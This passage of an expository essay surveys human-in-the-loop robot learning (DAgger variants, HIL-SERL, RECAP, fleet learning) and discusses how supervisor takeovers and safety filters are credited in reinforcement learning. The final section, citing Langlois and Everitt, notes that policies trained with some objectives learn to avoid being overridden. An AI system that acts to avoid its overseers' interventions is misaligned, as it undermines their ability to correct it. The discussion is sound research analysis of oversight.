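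On the real robot, the full method picked both tomatoes and put them in a bowl in 16 of 20 trials. A baseline that used only complete sequences of human corrections succeeded in 8, and a version that also used incomplete human sequences, but no relabelling, succeeded in 12. The difference of four successes between the versions with and without relabelling could be due to chance. The simulations are better evidence that relabelling helps, though the gains there were often small.

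About 8,300 of the samples that the full method used on the real robot contained no human action. The people who made the corrections had shaped the policy that labelled these samples, but nobody had judged the labels.

### A standard, a goal or only data

The human contributes only data to the learning algorithm. The data are pairs of situation and action, which don't record why the expert chose the action. If a program supplied the same pairs, the same training run would produce the same policy, and programs often do supply them. Mario's expert was a planner with full access to the game's internal state. *DreamVLA* (2026) uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation as its labeller, and *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) uses AI agents to produce the corrective demonstrations.

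But these data also determine what counts as a mistake during training. Ross and colleagues distinguish the cost of the task, which the learner may never observe, from the training loss, which measures disagreement with the expert. If an expert wrongly labels a peg on the rim "press down", training penalises a policy for lifting the peg but not for pressing down. The human therefore sets the standard of correctness one action at a time, and that standard can be wrong about the task.

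A goal is harder to find in the labels. An expert chooses "lift" because lifting helps get the peg into the hole, but the pair doesn't include that reason. DAgger copies behaviour, an approach that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes from trying to infer the hidden objective behind the behaviour.

A policy can learn to recover without anyone labelling the recoveries. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, slightly altered the recorded position of the arm and trained the policy to rejoin the demonstrated movement a few steps later. This made policies more robust across 51 simulated tasks. It works where returning to the demonstrated path is the right thing to do, which is an assumption the engineers make.

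### Whether the policy's norm is borrowed

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) gives a reason to think that the policy's norm is borrowed, meaning that the standard by which it succeeds or fails belongs to someone else. Butlin holds that an output is an action only if it results from learning that is sensitive to the consequences of outputs. Reinforcement learning meets this condition because it assigns credit for a reward to the earlier steps that made the reward possible. Supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning, only compares each output with the correct one, so it does not meet the condition.

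Butlin would not call a system trained on labels an agent, even if it behaved exactly like a reinforcement learning agent. The usefulness of its movements helps to explain them only because that usefulness influenced where the training data came from. Butlin counts even a frozen policy as an agent if it learned in the right way, whereas the enactive standard excludes it.

DAgger is a less clear case than Butlin's main example, a program that labels photographs, because a DAgger policy's actions affect which situations enter its training data, while the program's answers have no effect on which photograph comes next. The DAgger update still only compares "press down" with "lift", and does not depend on what either one led to. Consequences could matter at the last step, when someone picks the best policy. An engineer who did this by counting inserted pegs would be selecting for results, though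 one choice among 20 policies is very little selection.

Butlin also supplies much of the case against borrowing, which starts from functions. A heart is supposed to pump whether or not anybody wants it to, because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped. Butlin argues that training can similarly create functions by preserving settings that have the right effects. Training preserved the peg policy's parameters because they produced actions close to the labels. Producing such actions is therefore their function, and they malfunction when they fail to. This would remain true if the labellers later changed their minds.

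*How norms in technology ought to be interpreted* (2006) defends a similar idea about artefacts in general. It rejects the view that only the norms of human agents are genuine, and argues that it makes sense to say a watch ought to keep time. In *Offloading and Mistakes in Artifacts and Value*, Frugé argues that what makers impose on an artefact can go beyond what they had in mind, because the world helps determine the result.

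These arguments are compatible with Butlin's denial that such a policy is an agent, since something can have a function without being an agent, as a heart does. The policy can have the function of reproducing labelled actions while the goal of getting the peg into the socket remains the labellers'. It has that function because of its own history, even though people supplied the labels. The weak point is this reliance on history. A policy with identical parameters that came about by accident would have no function on this account, even though it would insert pegs equally well.

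### Two labellers who disagree

The idea of a borrowed norm assumes that the norm comes from one person. Osa and colleagues point out that many methods implicitly assume a single expert, and that with several, someone has to decide whom to imitate or how to combine them. In practice, engineers often pool the data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses corrections from human operators on several robots to update one shared policy. The indicator stored with each action records whether it came from a human or the policy, but not which human.

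Suppose the socket in the peg task is 20 mm deep and two people label the task equally often. The first accepts a loose fit and always answers "release" once the peg is 15 mm in, thinking that further pressing only wears out the socket. The second insists on full seating and answers "press down" until the peg reaches 20 mm.

Between 15 and 19 mm, half the labels are "release" and half are "press down". A policy trained with the logarithmic loss will learn to give each a probability of one half. If each press moves the peg 1 mm and the policy chooses afresh every time, the attempts end like this:

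| Final depth | Share of attempts | First labeller | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mm | 50% | Approves | Objects: not seated |
| 16 to 19 mm | 47% | Objects: needless pressing | Objects: not seated |
| 20 mm | 3% | Objects: needless pressing | Approves |

Nearly half the attempts end at a depth where neither person would have stopped, and neither would endorse the policy as a whole. Training that minimises squared error would instead average the two labels into a command that neither person gave, to press at half speed with the gripper half open.

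Averaging is not always harmful. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) compared single action sequences from a trained policy with the average of 16 and found no drop in average success on its benchmarks. Those 16 all came from one policy, though, rather than from two people with different standards.

Engineers could also reduce the conflict by having the policy commit to five or more steps at a time. Most attempts would then follow one labeller or the other, though which one would still be a matter of chance. Alternatively, they could train the policy to copy only the more common answer. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that this fails when most of the data is not expert behaviour. Here, the standard the policy learned would depend on which labeller had worked more shifts.

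The two people may also disagree less than it appears from their labels. If the first labeller did not mind extra pressing, full seating would satisfy both. The labeller could show this indifference by giving a set of acceptable actions, as in *From Action Labels to Sets*, but not by naming a single action.

If the pooled policy's norm is borrowed, it is not clear from whom. The policy reproduces the mixture of labels perfectly, so it meets the standard of its training, yet both labellers would complain. The closest candidate is the engineer who decided to pool the labels, but that engineer may never have thought about how deep the peg should go. This supports the view that a policy's function comes from its training as a whole and not from any one person's standard. It does not show that the policy has acquired a goal of its own, since the policy may release the peg at 17 mm on one attempt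 and at 15 mm on the next without aiming at either depth.

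## Taking over: the human replaces the robot's action

During a takeover, the supervisor moves the robot, and the recorded movement provides the labels. Unlike labeling afterwards, a takeover can also change how the episode ends, for example by getting the stuck peg off the rim and into the socket. The log then records a success that the supervisor and the robot's policy produced together.

### Who decides when to switch

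In *human-gated* control, the supervisor decides when to take over and when to hand control back. Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger, works this way and trains the robot to copy the person's actions during each takeover. *Learning from Fleet Experience* discards data from the start of each takeover, because operators may hesitate or move the controls abruptly.

In *robot-gated* control, software decides when to call on the person, as in ThriftyDAgger. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes two other such methods. LazyDAgger reacts to differences between the policy's action and the expert's, and RND-DAgger reacts to unfamiliar situations.

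AutoIntervene automatically triggers both the takeover and the return of control. It stores the camera images from each moment of the policy's training recordings, along with the actions that followed. While the policy controls the robot, the software looks for similar moments in these recordings and compares the recorded actions with the next 40 actions the policy proposes. It calls on the operator if the scene or the proposed actions differ too much from the recordings in two consecutive checks. During the takeover, the policy keeps proposing actions in the background, and it regains control once they match the recordings again.

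The thresholds come from six successful demonstrations that the researchers kept out of training. A proposal fails if it would rank among the worst 5% of scores from those demonstrations on either measure. For control to return, a proposal must fall outside the worst 30% on both. This stricter standard helps keep control from switching back and forth.

On seven two-armed tasks, the starting policies succeeded in an average of 30.9% of unassisted trials. After two rounds of takeovers and retraining, this rose to 80.0% with automatic switching and 68.6% when operators switched by hand. Operators were in control for an average of 123 seconds per task with automatic switching and 180 seconds when switching by hand. Tang and Zhi suggest that people tend to keep control after the robot has recovered, which fills the new data with situations the policy could already handle. Each task had only 25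 trials, and switching by hand did slightly better on two of the seven. The times also leave out any waiting between calls.

In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to switch control, and in AutoIntervene, a monitoring program decides. The policy does not make this decision in either method, although the term "robot-gated" may suggest that it does. In both methods, the person chooses the actions during the takeover. AutoIntervene signals for help when the scene or the policy's proposed action looks unlike the recordings, which does not mean that the policy has detected a mistake.

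In one test, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 cm so that the policy would fail to grasp its lid. The full monitor caught every failure and made no unnecessary calls in ten ordinary runs. Without the comparison of images, it caught none of the failures, because the policy kept proposing a normal reach to where the lid had been.

### HIL-SERL: takeovers with a reward

HG-DAgger treats the supervisor's action as the right answer. HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, uses takeovers in reinforcement learning instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

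1. An operator drives the robot to produce examples of finished and unfinished tasks. Software trains an image classifier on them, which then gives a reward when the task is finished and nothing otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The policy runs on the robot while a person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.
4. The software stores takeovers in two collections, one that began with the demonstrations and one for experience gathered during training. The policy's own steps go only into the second.
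5. Each training batch draws half its examples from each collection, so human actions have more influence than their share of the robot's time would give them.

The software also trains a function *Q*, which estimates how much reward will follow from taking an action in a given situation. It adjusts *Q* towards this target:

*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′)

*r* is the reward for the current step, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is an action the policy would choose there, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* at 0.99, a guaranteed success is worth about 0.61 when it is 50 steps away and 0.37 when it is 100 steps away. Training moves the policy towards actions with higher estimates, so the policy can depart from what the supervisor did if something else works better or faster.

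The team trained policies for 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card into a motherboard, threading a belt over two pulleys and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Each policy succeeded in all 100 evaluation trials. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, except for the belt task, which took six. The comparison policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

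The 49.7% average usually attributed to HG-DAgger includes two tasks, the Jenga whip and flipping an object in a pan, where the baseline was ordinary behavioural cloning. Without those tasks, the average for HG-DAgger is 54.2%. HG-DAgger had the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers, so most of the difference in results probably comes from how the two methods use the data.

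Takeovers were essential for some tasks but not others. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the reinforcement learning system inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard, but it flipped the object every time. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, it failed at all three tasks.

Butlin's condition for agency is that learning must be sensitive to the consequences of outputs. A HIL-SERL policy meets this condition, but an HG-DAgger policy does not, even if the same person took over at the same moments. Some HIL-SERL policies also recovered from interference. When someone forced a gripper open during a task, the policy grasped the object again and continued. Luo and colleagues give no success rates for these examples, and the human takeovers may have included some regrasping. The recoveries are still better evidence of a goal than the peg policy's repeated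 "press down". However, people set the standard of success by choosing the examples for the image classifier.

### Lower results in other laboratories

Other teams have had much less success with HIL-SERL. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, a September paper from Tsinghua University, compared it with HG-DAgger and their own method on five tasks. The table gives success rates from 60 trials without human help:

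| Task | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 16.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 1.7% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 6.7% | 38.3% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 0% | 5.0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cable branches | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

HG-DAgger outperformed HIL-SERL on every task, the reverse of the 2024 result. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports intermediate results for HIL-SERL on five other tasks, averaging 58.0% and ranging from 10% on an assembly task to 85% on pressing.

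There are several possible reasons:

- **Training time.** ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. If HIL-SERL had about as long, it had less than in most of the original experiments. But Liu and colleagues trained it for more than two hours on their assembly task and still got 10%.
- **Length of the task.** The cable task requires one policy to complete two rounds of grasping and routing before it earns any reward for success. The Berkeley team divided its longest assemblies into parts, trained a policy for each and linked them with scripted movements. This does not explain the plug result very well, since HIL-SERL had learned to pick up and insert a USB connector in 2.5 hours.
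- **Equipment.** The Tsinghua team adapted the public HIL-SERL code to a different arm, controller and set of sensor readings. The original paper stresses that the low-level controller needs great care.
- **The operator's habits.** The Berkeley team advises against repeatedly giving long takeovers that end in success, because they inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable. Operators in the ReF-HIL experiments could continue until the task was finished. The effect on the HIL-SERL runs is unknown.

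Each team also knew its own method best, and the ReF-HIL figures do not show how much results would vary between training runs. No published comparison separates these explanations. The 2024 result shows that HIL-SERL can reach 100% with a team that knows the system well, but another laboratory cannot expect the same result just by running the code.

### RECAP: labelling actions as better or worse

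HIL-SERL trains a small policy for each task. RECAP adapts the idea to large vision-language-action models. At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP to train the model π*0.6 to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

The robot first attempts the task, sometimes with an expert operator ready to take over. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Software uses these marks to train a *value function*, which estimates how well an attempt will go from a given moment. Each step before the last subtracts 1 point. The last step subtracts nothing if the attempt succeeded and a large number of points if it failed. For attempts that succeed, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

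The *advantage* of an action is the difference between how things went and what the value function predicted. Over a stretch of *N* steps, it is

*A* = (rewards over *N* steps) + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs 80 more steps to insert a peg. Ten steps later, the prediction is 60. The advantage is −10 − 60 + 80 = 10, because the robot has saved ten steps. If the peg instead gets stuck and the prediction rises to 100, the advantage is −10 − 100 + 80 = −30.

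Software turns this number into a label, "positive" if it exceeds a threshold for the task and "negative" otherwise. The label becomes part of the model's input, next to the written instruction. The model trains on both good and bad actions and learns which kind goes with each label. When the robot is in use, the software always supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that went with it in training.

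Amin and colleagues label every human correction as positive, whatever the value function estimates. If a supervisor first moves the peg the wrong way, that movement is labeled positive too. HIL-SERL instead scores human actions with its *Q* function, just as it scores the policy's. Amin and colleagues say their choice is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but acknowledge that experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts to improve details such as speed.

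On espresso making and the harder laundry task, the training on the robot's own attempts and corrections more than doubled *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except the harder laundry one, and it made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Not all of this required takeovers. On T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% after two rounds of training without corrections. In another test without corrections, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to mistakes. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each. On the box task, people made corrections in 360 of the 960 attempts per round, and throughput fell after the first round before doubling after the second. Amin and colleagues did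 not test how much of that gain came from the corrections.

### A fleet of 96 robots

The October 2026 fleet study stopped collecting corrections partway through training. It used two-armed AgiBot robots on five tasks, such as arranging flowers and packing a phone into its box. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average. HG-DAgger, with operators taking over on many robots in parallel, raised the average to 81.0%.

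From then on, the robots worked without takeovers. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The software put successful attempts from all the robots into a shared pool and trained the policy to copy them. It used failed attempts only to choose which parts of the successful ones the policy should train on more often. For each failure, it took a clip of up to three seconds from shortly before the end and searched the successful attempts for segments that passed through similar situations. The average success rate rose to 97.3%.

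*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested the policies without human help, in 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no training data. Six human teleoperators doing the same tasks succeeded about 81% of the time. The phone-packing task used 96 robots, while the other tasks used 16 or 32. Success on phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also had more data. With only eight robots, the new training made the policies for phone packing and stool assembly worse. The researchers suggest that there were too few successes to cover the ways the policy failed.

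Although the policy learned by copying, consequences determined what it copied. The paper's appendix shows why this is close to reinforcement learning. Let *J* be the probability of success, *π* the policy, and *o* and *a* the observation and action at each step. Then

∇*J* = *J* × E[Σ ∇ log *π*(*a* | *o*) | success]

The left side is the change in the policy's parameters that raises the success rate fastest. The expectation on the right is the direction in which copying successful attempts moves the parameters. The two point the same way because failed attempts have zero reward and add nothing to the average. This result applies to attempts by the current policy. The fleet's pool also holds attempts by earlier versions, so the result is an approximation in practice.

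This makes the fleet policy a better candidate for agency on Butlin's account than a DAgger policy, because consequences determined which attempts were kept, as well as which policy was finally chosen. People still decided what counted as success, and the process started from a policy that people had corrected.

### What a takeover implies about the steps before it

A supervisor usually takes over because something is going wrong, so a takeover also implies that the robot was behaving badly just before it. HG-DAgger does not use this information and learns only from what the supervisor does after taking over.

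In reinforcement learning, ignoring it can do harm. The supervisor brings the peg episode to success, but the same episode includes the policy's attempts to press the peg into the rim. Liu and colleagues argue that the final reward spreads back to these mistakes and makes them look useful. Their method uses a model that learned from demonstrations how a task normally progresses. When progress drops before a takeover, the software reduces the credit for that stretch, especially for its later steps. The reduction depends on how much higher the system had wrongly valued the policy's action than the supervisor's. Average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%.

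Other methods assign blame by time alone. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, describe an earlier method, Sirius, that marks a fixed number of steps before each takeover as poor and gives them no weight when the policy copies its data. Their own method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

*r*̃ₜ₋ᵢ = *r*ₜ₋ᵢ − *λρ*ⁱ

Here *t* is the last step before the takeover, *i* is the number of steps before *t*, *λ* sets the size of the penalty and *ρ* sets how quickly it shrinks for earlier steps. With *λ* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.8, the penalty in the peg episode would be 0.1 at step 120, 0.08 at step 119 and 0.064 at step 118. The penalty shrinks because it is less certain that earlier steps contributed to the takeover. In the ReF-HIL experiments, Luo and colleagues instead trained the system to assign up to ten preceding actions a lower value than a reference action learned from successful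 human experience.

A takeover can also count as a judgement on what the policy would have done next. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), operators wore headsets that displayed the policy's planned path in the workspace, so they could take over before an error. The policy kept making plans during the takeover. For each rejected plan, training taught the policy to prefer the movements the robot actually made over the same period. With five correction episodes per condition, the method averaged 70.3% success with one type of policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, and 76.9% compared with 57.8% with another.

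The software counts a plan as rejected if the operator keeps holding the trigger, and counts the last plan before release as accepted. An operator who holds the trigger a moment too long may therefore accidentally reject a good plan.

### How reaction delay distorts the judgement

All of these methods depend on when the supervisor reacts. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, list reasons supervisors react late. Supervisors may be distracted, the error may be too small to notice at first, or they may wait to see whether the policy recovers. They also tend to trust the policy more as it improves, so delays can grow during training.

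If the arm in the peg episode began to drift left at step 95, a method that labels the 15 steps before the takeover (106 to 120) as faulty would miss the start of the error. If the drift began at step 117 instead, the same method would label 11 harmless steps as faulty.

Late takeovers also change what the robot learns. If a supervisor grabs the controls just before a robot hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay in a simulation of a humanoid robot, using a program as the supervisor. With equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when takeovers came after a short delay and 3,343 after a long one. But very early takeovers leave few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

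Zhu and colleagues' method asks the person afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or was past preventing. It assumes that a supervisor takes over when the total cost of recent errors passes a threshold:

Σ *c*(*s*, *a*) > *α*

where *c* is the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *α* is higher for a later takeover. If one stretch of driving led to a takeover at *α* = 3 and another passed without one at *α* = 2, the first must have cost more than 3 and the second no more than 2. If the first had led to a takeover at *α* = 1 and the second had passed at *α* = 3, nothing would follow about which was worse. The software learns the cost function from the comparisons that do settle the order, and trains the policy to avoid costly actions.

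In a simulated motorway task with human supervisors, this policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. A method that treated the robot's actions in a fixed window before each takeover as mistakes failed in every run. At a simulated junction, the new method completed the task about as often as HG-DAgger and crashed somewhat less. It depends on supervisors judging reasonably well how late they took over. On the motorway, less accurate ratings raised its failure rate to 58%.

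Automatic switching removes the human delay, but the operator no longer judges when a takeover is needed. AutoIntervene starts a takeover when a monitoring program flags the preceding steps as unusual, even if the operator saw nothing wrong with them.

### Success with help and success alone

A robot's success rate under supervision includes tasks it completed with the supervisor's help. Luo and colleagues warn that the HG-DAgger training curves in their HIL-SERL experiments probably overstate how well the policy would do alone, because frequent takeovers led to successful endings.

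Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts under supervision:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 55 | 3 |
| At least one takeover | 40 | 2 |

The success rate with help is 95%. The policy's success rate alone could be from 55% to 97%, because nobody knows how the 42 attempts with takeovers would have ended without them. A cautious supervisor may have interrupted many that were going to succeed. The only way to find out is to run the policy again with no human intervening, as the ReF-HIL, AutoIntervene and fleet experiments did for their final results.

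The intervention rate cannot replace such a test. It often falls as a policy improves, but it can also fall because supervisors become more trusting, more tired or more tolerant of clumsy movements. Sometimes the reduction is planned. The HIL-SERL procedure has operators take over often at first and less as the policy improves. The rate fell to zero, but only the policies' success in every later evaluation trial showed that the improvement was real.

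The fleet study is a counterexample. Its intervention rate was zero once the researchers stopped using takeovers, but at that point the policy for charging a phone still failed in 40% of unaided trials.

Even a policy that succeeds alone can depend on people in other ways. Amin and colleagues point out that RECAP is not fully autonomous, because people label the results, correct mistakes and reset the scene between attempts. But if the policy issues all 200 commands in an unaided test of the peg episode, the supervisor is no longer a source of the robot's movements.

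Success in unaided trials does not show whether the policy has the goal of inserting the peg, because a policy that repeats one fixed movement can pass every trial if the socket never moves. A test that changes something partway through is more informative. For example, the HIL-SERL policy for memory cards still inserted the card into its slot while someone was moving the motherboard.

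## Is an override the robot's action or part of its world?

Suppose a peg is half in its socket. The policy proposes to push, but the supervisor takes over and guides the peg in, and the attempt earns a high reward. The training software can credit this reward to the guiding motion the arm made or to the push the policy proposed. This choice can change what the policy does once the supervisor has left.

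### Adding the supervisor to the model

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the robot carries out whatever action the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped this assumption. They started from the standard model, the *Markov decision process*, which uses these symbols:

- *P*_S(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
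- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*.
- *γ* is the discount on later rewards.
- *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*.

Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a selection function, *P*_A(*a* | *π*, *s*). This is the probability that the robot executes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is *π*. The function can represent a supervisor, a safety rule or a faulty motor. Langlois and Everitt call *π* the *virtual policy*, and they call the behaviour that results the *empirical policy*:

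*π̇*(*a* | *s*) = *P*_A(*a* | *π*, *s*)

If the policy always proposes to push and the supervisor turns 90% of pushes into guiding, the virtual policy pushes 100% of the time, while the empirical policy pushes 10% of the time and guides the other 90%. Without a supervisor, the two policies are the same.

### Pushing, stopping or guiding

Suppose the peg is half in and the episode ends after the next action. Pushing earns 2, stopping earns 5 and guiding earns 10. During training, the policy proposes pushing and stopping but never guiding. The supervisor replaces 90% of the pushes with guiding and leaves the stops alone.

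If the logged results are credited to the executed action, guiding gets a value of 10, stopping 5 and pushing 2. The policy learns to guide from the supervisor's takeovers, although it never proposed guiding itself.

If the log credits the proposed action, the value of pushing is the average of what happened after the policy proposed it:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2

Stopping is still worth 5, and guiding has no value because the policy never proposed it. The policy therefore learns to push. When the supervisor leaves, it keeps pushing and earns 2, less than it would earn by stopping.

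The figure of 9.2 correctly predicts the reward for proposing to push while the supervisor is present, but it is wrong for the robot acting alone. It also depends on how often the supervisor rescues a push. Pushing looks better than stopping only if that happens more than 37.5% of the time.

If the policy had sometimes proposed guiding, guiding would be worth 10 in either log, and the policy would prefer it. But crediting proposals shrinks the advantage of guiding over pushing from 8 points to 0.8, and a difference that small is easy to miss in noisy data.

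Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe four ways to record a step in which something has replaced the policy's action. The table applies them to the peg, with a penalty of 5 for each override where the method uses one:

| What the log credits | Push | Stop | Guide | Policy learns to | Reward without supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 2 | 5 | 10 | Guide | 10 |
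| Proposed action | 9.2 | 5 | No data | Push | 2 |
| Proposed action, with penalty | 4.7 | 5 | No data | Stop | 5 |
| Both, with penalty on the proposed action | 4.7 | 5 | 10 | Guide | 10 |

The penalty prevents the policy from relying on the supervisor, but it does not teach the policy to guide. The policy can learn that only if the log includes the supervisor's action.

Crediting the executed action treats the supervisor's command as though the robot had chosen it. If the proposed action gets the credit instead, the supervisor is part of the robot's environment, and is one more reason why pushing tends to turn out well.

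### Which learning objectives ignore overrides

Langlois and Everitt assume that the learner receives the executed action. Even then, the effect of overrides depends on what the learning method tries to achieve. Three of the four objectives they compare give each action a value of the form

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × (expected value of the next state)

and differ in how they value the next state. Suppose the robot is about to bring the peg to the half-in position. The software already has the right values for the three executed actions there, but the policy still always pushes. With no discounting, the objectives value that position as follows:

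| Objective | What it uses to value the position | Value | Effect of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | The best available action | 10 | Ignores them |
| Virtual policy value | The action the policy would propose | 2 | Ignores them |
| Empirical policy value | The action the robot would execute | 9.2 | Counts later ones but not the current one |
| Reward maximisation | The total reward of whole attempts | 9.2 | Counts all of them |

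The selection function *P*_A does not appear in the equations for the first two objectives, so their solutions are the same as if nobody intervened. As training continues, the policy switches from pushing to guiding, and the virtual policy value rises from 2 to 10. Both objectives therefore lead to the same policy.

Q-learning, a common method, uses the first objective. Langlois and Everitt proved that it reaches this solution if it keeps a separate value for every action in every state and the robot executes each of them repeatedly. But if the supervisor replaced every push, the robot would never execute one, so the software could not learn that pushing earns only 2.

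Reward maximisation takes overrides into account because it judges a policy only by its score, which overrides affect. *Evolution strategies*, which try many variations of a policy and keep what scores well, work this way. A robot using the empirical policy value allows for overrides when it predicts later steps, but chooses its current action as if it were certain to execute it. The equations for this value do not always have a solution.

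Earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues had suggested instead that *off-policy* methods, which can learn from actions their current policy did not choose, ignore overrides, while *on-policy* methods do not. But Langlois and Everitt found an on-policy method that also ignores them, so this distinction does not explain why some methods ignore overrides and others do not. When the objective takes overrides into account, some policies learn to avoid being overridden.

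Ignoring changes to the action is not always desirable. In one of the test games, a simulated robot can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves often replace the ones it chooses. The robot trained with Q-learning ignored this effect and drank the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that it would learn to avoid the whisky if the log recorded the moves it chose instead of the ones it executed, because the random replacements would then be part of its environment.

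### Overrides that stay after training

A *safety filter* is software that checks each proposed action and changes any that could be dangerous. Krasowski and colleagues' survey looks at 13 general methods that replace or adjust actions in this way and identifies which action each one records as producing the result. Eleven record the proposed action, six of them with a penalty, and only two record the executed one.

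One reason is technical. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that on-policy methods have to record the proposed action because they need data from their current policy. Off-policy methods can use either the proposed action or the one the robot executes. Recording the proposed action has the same effect as training the robot in a world where the filter is always present. The policy may come to depend on the filter and do badly without it, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not consider this a problem if the filter stays on.

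Training a policy with the safety filter in place can even be an advantage. A drone followed its path poorly when a filter was added to a policy that had trained without one, and flew more smoothly with a policy that had trained with the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training in a filtered environment need not lower the best performance a safe policy can reach. *FAITH* (2026) likewise treats the filter as part of the dynamics the policy faces, and keeps it for deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) stresses that deployment must use the same filter as training.

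The same reasoning applies to people. If a supervisor will always be there to rescue 90% of pushes, 9.2 is the right value for pushing, although it doesn't account for the supervisor's time. If the robot will work alone, the value should be 2. Engineers therefore need to know who will be present after training before they choose what to record.

### What HIL-SERL and I3L record

In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues credit the executed action, so during a takeover they store the human's command in place of the policy's. The software values the next situation using an action the policy would choose there. HIL-SERL therefore comes closest to the virtual policy value objective, and in theory it should ignore overrides. In the peg example, it would give guiding a value of 10 and pushing a value of 2.

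In practice, the policy's mistakes can still get some credit for the rescue, a problem that Liu and colleagues set out to correct. This probably happens because HIL-SERL estimates values with a neural network instead of keeping a separate value for each action. In the earlier episode, the policy presses the peg into the rim at step 120, and the supervisor lifts it at step 121. The value of the mistake at step 120 depends on what would follow if the policy pressed down again at step 121. The log contains only the lift at step 121, so the network has to estimate the value of pressing there, and the lift's success may make that estimate too high.

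Some of that credit may be deserved later in training. Once the policy has learned to lift the peg by itself, getting stuck on the rim causes only a short delay.

Liu and colleagues' method removes part of the credit and also trains the policy directly on the supervisor's actions. Its intervention rate averaged 32.3% across their five tasks, compared with 47.1% for HIL-SERL. The comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from correcting the credit.

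I3L stores both the proposed and the executed actions, but the training method that worked best, HG-DAgger, copies only the executed ones from demonstrations and takeovers, so deleting the proposed actions from the log would not change the resulting policy. There are no rewards to credit to either action, and the supervisor's command becomes the action to copy.

This makes it important to record who was in control, because without rewards, a log of executed actions does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. In simulation, Ai and colleagues also tried copying every executed action, including the policy's own. On a task that involved putting strawberries in a bowl, the resulting policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials, compared with 92.8% for HG-DAgger. On a task with a fridge and a radio, the rates were much closer, at 88.0% and 90.0%.

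Even HG-DAgger does not completely separate the person's actions from the policy's in I3L. The peg policy learns sequences of 16 actions, and a sequence that starts during a takeover can continue after the person lets go, so the policy may learn to copy some of its own actions.

Other systems make more use of the disagreement between the two actions. The Tsinghua researchers who developed ReF-HIL object that HIL-SERL uses corrections only as data and ignores the person's judgement that the robot should behave differently. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) records both actions and assigns a value of +1 to the human's and −1 to the policy's, without using any task reward. In the peg example, guiding would get +1 and pushing −1, regardless of the reward they actually lead to.

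*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, in which the start of a takeover counts as a negative reward. This makes the takeover an undesirable event in the robot's world. The advantage is that the supervisor's correction doesn't need to be nearly optimal, since the penalty indicates only that something was wrong.

### Supervisors who do not fit the model

Treating the supervisor as part of the environment works only if the override depends only on the current state and the action the policy proposes there. Langlois and Everitt's selection function is broader because it can depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might inspect the policy's neural network before letting the robot continue. The same action in the same state could then have different results for two policies, so such a supervisor cannot be part of an environment with fixed rules.

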